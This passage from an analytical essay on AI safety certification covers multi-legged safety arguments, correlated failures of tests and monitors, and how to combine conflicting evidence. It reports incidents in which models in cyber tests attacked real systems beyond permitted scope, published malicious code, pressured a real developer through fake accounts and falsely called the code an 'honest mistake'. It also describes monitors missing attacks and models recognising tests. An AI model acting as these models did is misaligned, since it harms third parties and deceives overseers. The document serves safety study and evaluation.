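The mixed case does well in this model because the proof and the test have independent assumptions. Two proofs with independent assumptions would do slightly better, giving 99% confidence compared with 98.1%. But two proofs about the email agent's permission code would probably start from the same written rule, and if that rule left out a kind of leak, both would be worthless. If this made both sets of assumptions false 5% of the time, two proofs would give 95% confidence. A certifier should therefore choose the second method for its different assumptions, and using a different technique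 is only one way to get them.

Bloomfield and Littlewood don't expect full independence in practice. If the company discovered that its test emails looked nothing like its real ones, it would learn that it doesn't understand its own mail very well, and it should then be less sure that its specification covers everything that matters. Separate teams don't guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a 1986 study by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, who found that for more than a century physicists around the world had been overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light.

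In principle, two legs can do better than independent ones if assessors design each to avoid the other's weak points. However, a leg that assumes less needs more evidence to support the same claim. The bigger problem is that nobody can look up p or r for an AI system, and Bloomfield and Littlewood call assigning these numbers a huge difficulty. The model is good for comparing possible safety cases, but a certificate stating exactly 98.1% confidence would be misleading.

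### When good results lower confidence

A second leg never does harm in the two-leg model, but it can in the more detailed model that Littlewood and Wright (2007) built in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. One leg consists of tests, and a judge decides whether the system failed each one. The other is a proof that the system meets its specification. The model allows for a faulty judge, a wrong specification, or both at once. It also assumes the worst about each fault, so a faulty judge never reports a failure, and every system passes a proof against a wrong specification.

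In one example, the doubt about the claim is 0.12 with the proof alone, 0.12 with 4,602 failure-free tests alone, and 0.045 with both. Using both is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts as if the proof and the tests were independent would give about 0.014.

The example is also favourable to combining methods, because the judge and the specification are both wrong only 10% of the time, whereas independent errors would coincide 17.5% of the time. The same formula gives a combined doubt of about 0.07 if the errors are independent, and about 0.09 if they coincide 25% of the time. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the judge and the specification are each wrong 20% of the time and both wrong 10% of the time, which is more often than chance. The proof alone then leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the tests alone leave 0.074, while combining them reduces the doubt only to 0.062.

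Good test results can make an assessor less confident. In an example where the safety argument rests on testing alone, an assessor starts out 99.6% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. After the system passes all 17,921 tests, the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%.

If the specification is right, the assessor thinks the system probably fails about once in 2,500 uses. That is good enough for the claim, but it should produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. The chance of seeing none is less than 1%, whereas a clean record is certain if the judge is faulty. The assessor originally put the chance of a faulty judge at only 0.6%, but seeing no failures raises that to 47%.

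A faulty judge wouldn't by itself make the system dangerous, but this assessor believes that a faulty judge usually comes with a wrong specification, perhaps because the same people wrote both. The assessor also believes that a system built to a wrong specification fails about a third of the time. The chance of a wrong specification rises from 0.4% to 33%, so the assessor loses confidence in the system.

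Something similar could happen with the email agent. If the company expects even a good agent to leak a record now and then, and a language model that judges the tests reports no leaks in 17,921 attacks, the company should check the judge before trusting the result. An assessor could do this with little effort by adding a few known leaks to the test records and seeing whether the judge finds them. In Littlewood and Wright's model, a faulty judge finds nothing, so catching even one planted leak would show that the judge isn't faulty and raise confidence in the system to above 99.9%. Real judges tend to miss some kinds of leak and not others, so the assessor would have to plant several kinds.

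A supportive second leg can lower confidence in the same way. In another example, 10,006 clean tests alone raise an assessor's confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof alone raises it to 96.6%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. The assessor thought there was only about a 1% chance that the system was perfect, so a successful proof of perfection makes them doubt the specification. The chance they assign to its being wrong rises from 0.03% to 3.8%. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a faulty judge, so the proof reduces their trust in the tests too.

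Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching through possible beliefs with a computer. They admit that some of the numbers look unlikely for real experts, and they take no position on how often such cases occur in practice. The effect also depends on the claim, since in their model clean tests can't reduce confidence in the claim that a system never fails. Still, the examples show that a certifier can't just add up good results, because a result that looks too good may mean something is wrong with the test.

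### Varied evidence from unreliable instruments

Philosophers have similarly found that varied evidence does not always support a hypothesis more strongly than repetitive evidence, contrary to the common view. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) modeled an instrument as either fully reliable or giving random answers. They showed that under some conditions, positive results from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from several independent ones.

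Suppose a scan for deception has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable scan returns "safe" at random 20% of the time. Two "safe" results from one scan raise the odds that the agent is safe by a factor of 3.8, while one "safe" result from each of two independent scans raises them by a factor of only 2.4. An unreliable scan would return "safe" twice only 4% of the time, so the repeated result is evidence that the scan is reliable. Using two scans gives stronger evidence if each has a 50% chance of being reliable and an unreliable one returns "safe" half the time. In that case, two "safe" results from one scan raise the odds fivefold, and one from each of two scans raises them ninefold.

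Unreliable safety tests seldom give random results, however. If an agent behaves well because it recognises a test, the test will return "safe" every time, and repeating it adds nothing. More generally, François Claveau found in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) that when unreliable sources are systematically biased, fully independent sources once again confirm more than fully dependent ones. But he also found that making sources partly more independent doesn't always strengthen the evidence. Claveau and Grenier later found that the thesis fails in even more circumstances, and that it can fail whatever the probability that the sources are unreliable.

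*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both earlier models for assuming that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. Many AI tests are informative but imperfect, so neither model fits them exactly. It helps a certifier to know how each method goes wrong, because repeating a test can show that its results aren't random, but finding out whether they are biased takes a different method.

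### Three explanations of the same incidents

In July 2026, for example, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

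Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model attacked unrelated systems after its practice target shut down.

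Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had mostly treated what they found as part of a simulation, which Anthropic considered arguably reasonable given the information in their prompts. The evidence for what the models believed came largely from their written reasoning.

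A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two problems with the models themselves. The models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that confirmed both problems, now calling them biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

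#### Why the earlier audits gave no warning

Before each release, Anthropic red-teams the model with an automated auditing tool, a more elaborate version of Petri, and publishes the results in a safety report called a system card. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both problems. Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials.

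The audits gave a faint signal about Mythos 5 too. Anthropic had trained two versions, and the one it released behaved slightly worse in its alignment tests. The difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found the released version much more usable.

The audits missed how serious the problem was because none of them had put a model in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Every scenario the auditing tool ran had this gap, so running many of them did not help. Other checks that might have caught the incidents were limited. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished.

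In March, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and suspected that the model had other worrying behaviours that no one had detected. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

That evidence depends on someone noticing an incident when it happens. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into a third party's systems during a test in January. The test took place before release, so the break-in doesn't contradict what METR said about public use, but it shows that a real incident could go unnoticed for about seven months.

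#### What changed the explanation

For the September assessment, Anthropic combined four methods. Its researchers read the models' reasoning more thoroughly, asked the models questions at various points in the records, examined their internal activity, and reran parts of the incidents after editing what the models saw.

The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently read the evidence correctly, but hadn't done so while pursuing the task.

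The researchers then used edited reruns to test whether the mistaken belief explained the attack. They added stronger signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, yet it continued to act outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous message that it had reached the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. If the July explanation had been complete, strong evidence that the internet was real should have changed the model's behavior much more.

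The results of the reruns differed by model. Opus 4.7's main mistake was about whether it had permission. It had already identified the company it was attacking as real, and more evidence of this hardly changed its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it interacted with the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

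The research model had seemed the most reassuring in July because it stopped when it realised that its target was real. When the researchers reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original record may have been luck.

Interpretability supported the new explanation but contributed less than the other methods. In 44 of 234 actions that Mythos 5 described as simulated, translations of its internal activity suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive and says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, the assumption that misled the company in July. The reruns and the comparison with fresh copies don't depend on the model's account of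 its motives, and seem to provide the strongest evidence in the assessment.

The four methods still share weaknesses. Language models graded many of the results, and Anthropic couldn't check all the grades by hand. In some of the longer reruns, a Claude model also simulated the computer systems. An error by those models could affect several methods at once, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

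#### Monitors that missed different incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the attacks. One monitor, which checks records after the event, including the model's reasoning, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the records, it flagged about 50%. The July report contained the same mistake because it relied on the same evidence.

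Hiding the reasoning from every monitor wouldn't solve the problem. The research model's attack was hard to recognise from its actions alone, and the monitor caught it only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. The table compares this monitor with a classifier that Anthropic uses in its coding product to block dangerous actions as they happen.

| Incident | Actions the live classifier would have blocked | Monitor that reads the record afterwards |
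|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it |
| Research model | 7% | Caught it |

Each system did badly on a different one of the three incidents, so using both would have been much better than using either alone. Three incidents are far too few to show that this pattern is reliable, but they are real cases in which two imperfect checks had different weaknesses, which auditing games with planted faults can't provide.

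Anthropic has since added simulations of the incidents to its pre-release tests. In one simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third of runs, and only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. The result is encouraging, but running more simulations can't show what the models would do if they were sure that the harm was real, because they could correctly recognize those as simulations too.

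### Measuring and reducing common failure

Assessors can measure how often two methods fail together if they have systems with known faults. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a ratio for software that one AI writes and another checks. It divides the rate at which flaws get past both AIs by the rate expected if the two failed independently. A ratio of 1 means they fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail on the same cases.

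The same calculation works for two assessment methods. Suppose assessors plant one fault in each of 200 versions of the email agent. A red team misses 40 of the faults and an internal scan misses 50. If the misses were independent, about ten faults (20% of 25% of 200) would escape both. If 30 escape both, the ratio is 3, and a certifier who assumed independence would expect only a third of the true number.

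Showing that joint failures are rare is much harder. To be 95% confident that two methods together miss fewer than 1% of faults, assessors would need to test 299 faulty models without a single joint miss, and AuditBench has only 56. The ratio could also be much worse for a fault that no one has thought to plant.

Using AI models from different companies only partly reduces shared failures. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ghanem describes two recent versions of the experiment with AI-written programs. In one, coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs, and many of the shared failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number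 of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, which covered 12 models and 224 problems, voting among five programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently.

A certifier that uses language models as judges should expect something similar, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text. Ghanem also cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. The certifier therefore has to measure the ratio again whenever a judge or the system under test changes.

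Checks that don't use a language model can help more. An ordinary program can search the email agent's outgoing messages for customer numbers without sharing a language model's blind spots. But it will miss a paraphrased record, so the certifier still needs a judge that understands language. Ghanem points out that such programs, like proofs, are independent only for the faults they cover.

An assessor who reads the automated judge's verdict first may adopt the judge's assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that assessors form their own judgement before they see the verdict. A certifier could also have different teams write the test scenarios, the specification and the instructions for the judge, so that one person's misunderstanding doesn't end up in all three.

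These measures only deal with common failures that someone has thought of. For the rest, a certifier can decide in advance how much independence it will give credit for. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's model, if the certifier always allows a 1% chance that all the legs rest on false assumptions, adding legs can't raise its confidence above 99%. A developer who needs a stronger claim would have to show that the allowance is too high, which another test of the same kind wouldn't do.

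## How conflicting results become one verdict

Methods that fail independently disagree more often than methods that fail together. If three independent methods are each wrong about 10% of systems, they will disagree on about 27% of systems. If they always failed together, they would never disagree, and the certifier would get no warning when they were wrong. A certifier who chooses varied methods will therefore regularly have to turn mixed results into a single yes or no.

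### Discordant evidence

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) that supporters of varied evidence had paid too little attention to conflicting results. He accepted that agreement between independent methods is valuable, but thought that in practice the methods often disagree. In one of his examples, researchers disagreed about whether people catch influenza mainly through contact or through the air, and different kinds of evidence favoured different answers.

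Results can be inconsistent, meaning that they support opposite conclusions, or incongruous, meaning that they can't be compared in common terms. Suppose the email agent resists 98% of the attacks in a fixed test, but a red team extracts the customer database on its ninth day. An internal scan also finds that a pattern associated with obeying hidden commands is active in 4% of messages. The first two results seem inconsistent. The third is incongruous with them because nobody knows how to convert it into a number of leaked records.

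Stegenga added a mathematical argument in *An Impossibility Theorem for Amalgamating Evidence* (2013). The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of the conditions are that the group must prefer A to B if every voter does, and that no single voter may always decide the result. Stegenga treated each method as a voter that ranks hypotheses by how well its evidence supports them, and derived a similar impossibility result for combining those rankings.

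Arrow's theorem threatens certification less than it may seem. A certifier who can only certify or refuse has two options, and majority voting between two options meets all of Arrow's conditions. The theorem also assumes that each method supplies only a ranking. Samir Okasha's *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011) applies the theorem to the choice between scientific theories and points to a solution Amartya Sen developed for voting, which is to use information about how much better one option is than another. Assessors who know how often each method flags safe and unsafe systems have that information and can apply Bayes' rule. But they seldom know those rates, so Stegenga is right that two competent experts can weigh the same results differently and have no agreed rule for resolving the disagreement.

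Some conflicts disappear when the certifier checks the results against the exact claim being certified. If the certificate would state that no outsider can extract the database, one successful extraction by the red team refutes it, however many tests the agent passed. That extraction matters much less if the certificate would state only that the agent resists at least 95% of familiar hidden commands. Conflicts are harder to resolve when nobody has seen the failure itself, such as when a scan indicates deception in an agent that has never been caught deceiving anyone.

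### Three methods and three voting rules

The simplest way to reach a verdict when methods disagree is to count flags. Suppose three independent methods each miss 10% of unsafe systems and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If a single flag blocks certification, an unsafe system passes only when all three methods miss it, which happens 0.1³ of the time, or 0.1%. But the certifier also refuses every safe system that gets at least one false flag, which is 1 − 0.9³ of them, or 27.1%. If blocking requires two flags, both error rates are 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If it requires all three, 27.1% of unsafe systems pass and the certifier refuses 0.1% of safe ones.

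In the last two columns of the table, the methods' errors are not all independent. Each method's error rates are still 10%, but all three methods wrongly pass the same 5% of unsafe systems, perhaps because those systems recognise tests, and wrongly fail the same 5% of safe systems. The remaining errors are independent.

| Flags needed to block | False acceptance, independent | False rejection, independent | False acceptance, shared errors | False rejection, shared errors |
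|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Two | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19.2% | 5.0% |

Shared errors weaken the strictest rule the most. Its false acceptance rate rises fiftyfold, and it still rejects nearly a fifth of safe systems. Almost all the unsafe systems that get through are ones that every method wrongly passes, so no rule for counting flags would stop them. If the errors coincided completely, every rate in the table would be 10%.

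Which rule is best depends on what each mistake costs. Let R be the cost of a false acceptance divided by the cost of a false rejection, and suppose one applicant in ten is unsafe. The average cost per applicant, measured in false rejections, is then

0.1 × R × (false acceptance rate) + 0.9 × (false rejection rate)

With independent errors, the two-flag rule has the lowest expected loss when R is between 1 and 81. Above 81, the certifier should block a system on a single flag, and below 1 it should require all three. R might be 5 for an agent that sorts newsletters. For a model that could help someone cause a disaster, it might be many thousands, which justifies refusing many safe systems. With the shared errors in the table, the single-flag rule is worthwhile only when R exceeds 162, because the extra strictness catches few additional unsafe systems.

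Voting also treats every flag as equally informative. Suppose two methods pass a system and the third flags it. If all three have the error rates above, each pass divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine and the flag multiplies them by nine. The chance that it is unsafe falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Now suppose the third method wrongly flags only 1% of safe systems. Its flag then multiplies the odds by 90, and the chance is about 11%, slightly higher than before testing. The two-flag rule would certify the system in both cases.

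### Recording doubts instead of counting flags

In a safety case, the assessor records each conflicting result as a doubt about the step of the argument it could undermine. The developer has to answer the doubt or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone then judges whether the whole argument still supports the claim.

Suppose the email agent's developer claims that customer records will leak less than once in 100,000 emails. The red team has already extracted records by asking the agent to describe customers in its own words. The developer adds a filter, the red team attacks again for two weeks and fails, and the assessor marks the doubt as answered. Then a scan indicates that the agent recognised a third of the messages in the fixed test as artificial. This makes the fixed test weaker evidence but doesn't show whether the agent leaks records, so a count of flags can't capture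 it. In a safety case, the assessor can record it against the assumption that the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work. The developer then has to support the claim with evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption.

British regulators formally introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers have long worried about doing them badly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already wanted to conclude. They think safety cases for frontier AI risk this, since developers usually argue that a finished model is safe because they could not find problems with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and that testing is only one part of the argument.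 They also found a published AI template that gives evidence for a claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of the opposing "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues recommended, because authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases. But they add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection doesn't show that it's a bad idea to have an opponent write one alongside a safety case. Having someone with a reason to look for doubts seems the best protection against a document written to confirm that a system is safe.

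The main drawback of a safety case is that two certifiers can read the same argument, agree on every fact, and still differ about whether an unanswered doubt is serious enough to refuse a certificate. A voting rule may be crude, but it gives the same verdict to every applicant with the same results.

### Putting a number on confidence

If assessors could state their confidence as a probability, a certifier could compare it with a threshold and regain some of that consistency. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried stating confidence this way for part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. They used Assurance 2.0, the framework later used to review DeepMind's safety case.

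The number expresses confidence in the argument, which is separate from any probability stated in the claim. It is like the track record of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20. A developer can therefore make a strong claim with little confidence, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, or a weaker claim with more confidence, such as that the chance of a given amount of damage is below some figure.

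The part they examined had seven components, all of which had to hold, and a complete safety case has many more. They combined confidence in the components in two ways, by multiplying the probabilities and by adding up the doubts. Either way, 95% confidence in the overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. If assessors were only 95% confident in each component, multiplying would give 70% confidence overall and adding the doubts would give 65%.

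Few people could defend a figure of 99.3% for a judgement about what hackers will do with a model next year. Human estimates of this kind are subjective, and outsiders can't easily reproduce them. Barrett and colleagues therefore tried a variant of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates, with language models in place of the experts. This makes the estimates easier to repeat and potentially more transparent, but they could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share blind spots.

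The result is less discouraging for arguments with a different structure. In the part that Barrett and his colleagues studied, every component was a possible point of failure, but several separate arguments for one claim can support each other, as in the model of two argument legs. They leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms. They still recommend estimating the numbers, because it helps developers find out which doubts matter most. They also want common guidelines, since they knew of none for frontier AI.

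### Choosing which results to stress

Without a fixed rule for combining results, the developer can influence the verdict by choosing which results to emphasise. A developer who runs three methods and submits only the best result, like one who shops among three assessors, is in effect using the most lenient rule in the table, which has a false acceptance rate of 27.1% if the errors are independent.

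Selective reporting can badly distort a body of evidence. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues checked 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator against what appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies or researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the regulator considered only 51% of all 74 positive.

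AI developers have similar freedom, even if they publish much more than drug companies used to. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that safety test results can change with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged. A developer could try several arrangements and report only one without readers knowing.

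Outside reviews don't fully solve this. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the terms, but a reader who sees only published reviews can't know whether a less favourable one would have appeared.

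Thresholds can be as open to judgment as the evidence. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The change was cautious and Anthropic explained it, but Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such ratings come down to "vibes". He agrees with most of the decisions about the next version, but asks what higher score on the biology tests would have triggered a stricter category.

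The usual remedy in medicine is to register the plan first. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but researchers could no longer pick a favourable outcome afterwards.

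For the email agent, the developer and the certifier would agree on a plan before testing begins. The plan would specify the version under test, the methods, the people who apply them, the number of attempts and what result counts as a flag. It would also specify how many flags block certification and when a result is too unreliable to count. The certifier would receive every result, including those from abandoned tests. The test questions could stay secret if the certifier deposited a sealed copy with a third party.

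Such a plan shouldn't prevent a red team from following an unexpected lead. Under a sensible rule, an unplanned finding can count against a system immediately, but can count in its favour only after someone has repeated it in a planned test. Feakins and colleagues would probably object to anything more rigid, because they think safety cases should stay flexible and specific to their context. The certifier can respect that by setting rules for how assessors treat doubts while leaving the content of the argument open.

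### Two readings of the Mythos 5 replays

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows how hard it is to reach a verdict when no one has agreed on a rule for resolving conflicting results. From July 25 to 28, 2026, the institute tested the hacking ability of seven models in 122 runs, asking them to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber operations. Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

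In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and concluded that the target system obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found a project there owned by a real developer with no connection to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model then submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When another programmer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. The developer never approved the change, and the institute found no real-world harm.

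#### What the model did and what it said

The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23, although they had shared and discussed findings during the work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the institute's account. The institute's researchers returned to the moment before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary, so the researchers could edit that summary and let the model continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.

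The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack would do harm. After about four edits, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The two methods therefore conflicted, and a certifier who had only interviewed the model would have been badly misled. This conflict is easy to resolve because the claim to be certified is about what the model does. The interviews still help to explain the failure, since they show that the model could reach the right judgement when it was not pursuing the task. But interviews are fragile, because their results depend on the question asked. Six of seven models often attacked after stating that an attack would harm real people,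 but when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch between statement and action was clear in just three.

#### Why the newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
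| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's replays followed the same pattern. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in runs restarted from one point in the original record, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

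The two organisations differ over what the improvement means. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The institute's researchers write that they can't confidently credit better alignment, because the newer Claude models also recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. Both positions can be true, since training may have helped even if nobody can tell how much. They disagree mostly about which explanation to put first, but that could decide whether a certifier accepts the result.

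Mythos 5.1 attempted a delivery in one of 300 runs. As a rough calculation, suppose it never attacks when it recognises a test. If it attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it doesn't recognise one, it must have recognised about 298 of the runs, and recognition would explain the whole improvement. That seems unlikely, though the scenarios were all simulated in a similar way, which may have made them easier to recognise. If it recognised 285, it attacked in one of the remaining 15, or about 7%. Better training would then account for most of the improvement, but the model would still be far too dangerous to certify for unsupervised work on the open internet.

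Other evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a very tentative experiment that added one line telling a model that the task measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but the rate for Fable 5.1, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This gives some reason to doubt that recognition explains all of Mythos 5.1's good result, although cheating on a task is quite different from attacking a stranger. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits found signs that recognising a test had influenced a choice in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much the recognition changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

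Models with the same score can also have different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable version might overcome. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt.

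Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had wrongly reasoned the same way about a real person. A certifier following this advice would refuse to certify both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra for this kind of work. The verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the applicant must demonstrate safety, as under the ISO/IEC definitions, unresolved doubt about recognition is enough to refuse. If the certifier must point to a failure, one attempt in 300 runs might not be enough, depending on the threshold.

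The certifier could settle more of this in advance by stating in the plan, for example, that clean runs count only if the model shows no sign of recognising the test in its written reasoning or internal activity, and that at least 300 such runs are needed. If too few runs qualified, the developer would have to provide more realistic tests or repeat the runs with the model's awareness of the test suppressed. Redwood Research, a safety research group, argues that the case for releasing Mythos-level models currently rests more on the prior belief that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe than on alignment assessments. A developer who relied on that belief would have to state it as an assumption in the safety case, so that an assessor could challenge it.

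## Where regulated safety claims need fixed standards

A plan for resolving conflicting results binds only the developer and the certifier who agreed to it. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to buy an email agent. But when a government makes a certificate a condition of sale, or a court uses one to decide who pays for a leak, the certification decision affects people who had no say in the plan. The state then needs a published standard to justify the decision to them.

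### What law needs from a standard

Developers can obey a rule only if they can find out what it requires. Lawyers call this principle notice. American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people can't understand, and European courts apply a similar principle of legal certainty. Lack of notice has already been a problem in AI regulation. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the US government wasn't publishing its rules for frontier models, which annoyed smaller developers. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could discuss the rules at a White House meeting that week.

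Law also has to treat like cases alike. If two equally safe email agents get different verdicts because one assessor was stricter, the developer whose agent failed has a legitimate complaint, even if the strict assessor was right.

A developer who thinks the certifier made a mistake needs someone to appeal to. Judges and appeal panels usually check whether the certifier followed the rules, considered the evidence and gave reasons, and they seldom repeat the technical assessment. A finding that "this agent is not safe enough" gives them almost nothing to check, unlike a finding that "this agent leaked records in 4 of 300 planned attacks, and the limit was 1." The EU's AI Act requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of independent assessors, including decisions on certificates.

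Finally, courts need a basis for liability. American courts usually treat a product as defective if it broke a safety regulation meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If the product complied, they take that into account but can still find it defective. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, courts will similarly have to presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts can apply these rules only if they can tell whether the developer met the requirement.

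### Four things a rule can fix

A rule for email agents could fix any of the following:

- **The claim and its threshold.** For example, the agent sends a customer record outside the company without approval in fewer than 1 in 100,000 emails.
- **The procedure.** This covers who picks the assessor, how long the assessment lasts, what access the assessor gets and how mixed results become a verdict.
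- **The reporting.** The rule can set out what the assessor writes down, who may read it and how soon the developer must disclose an incident.
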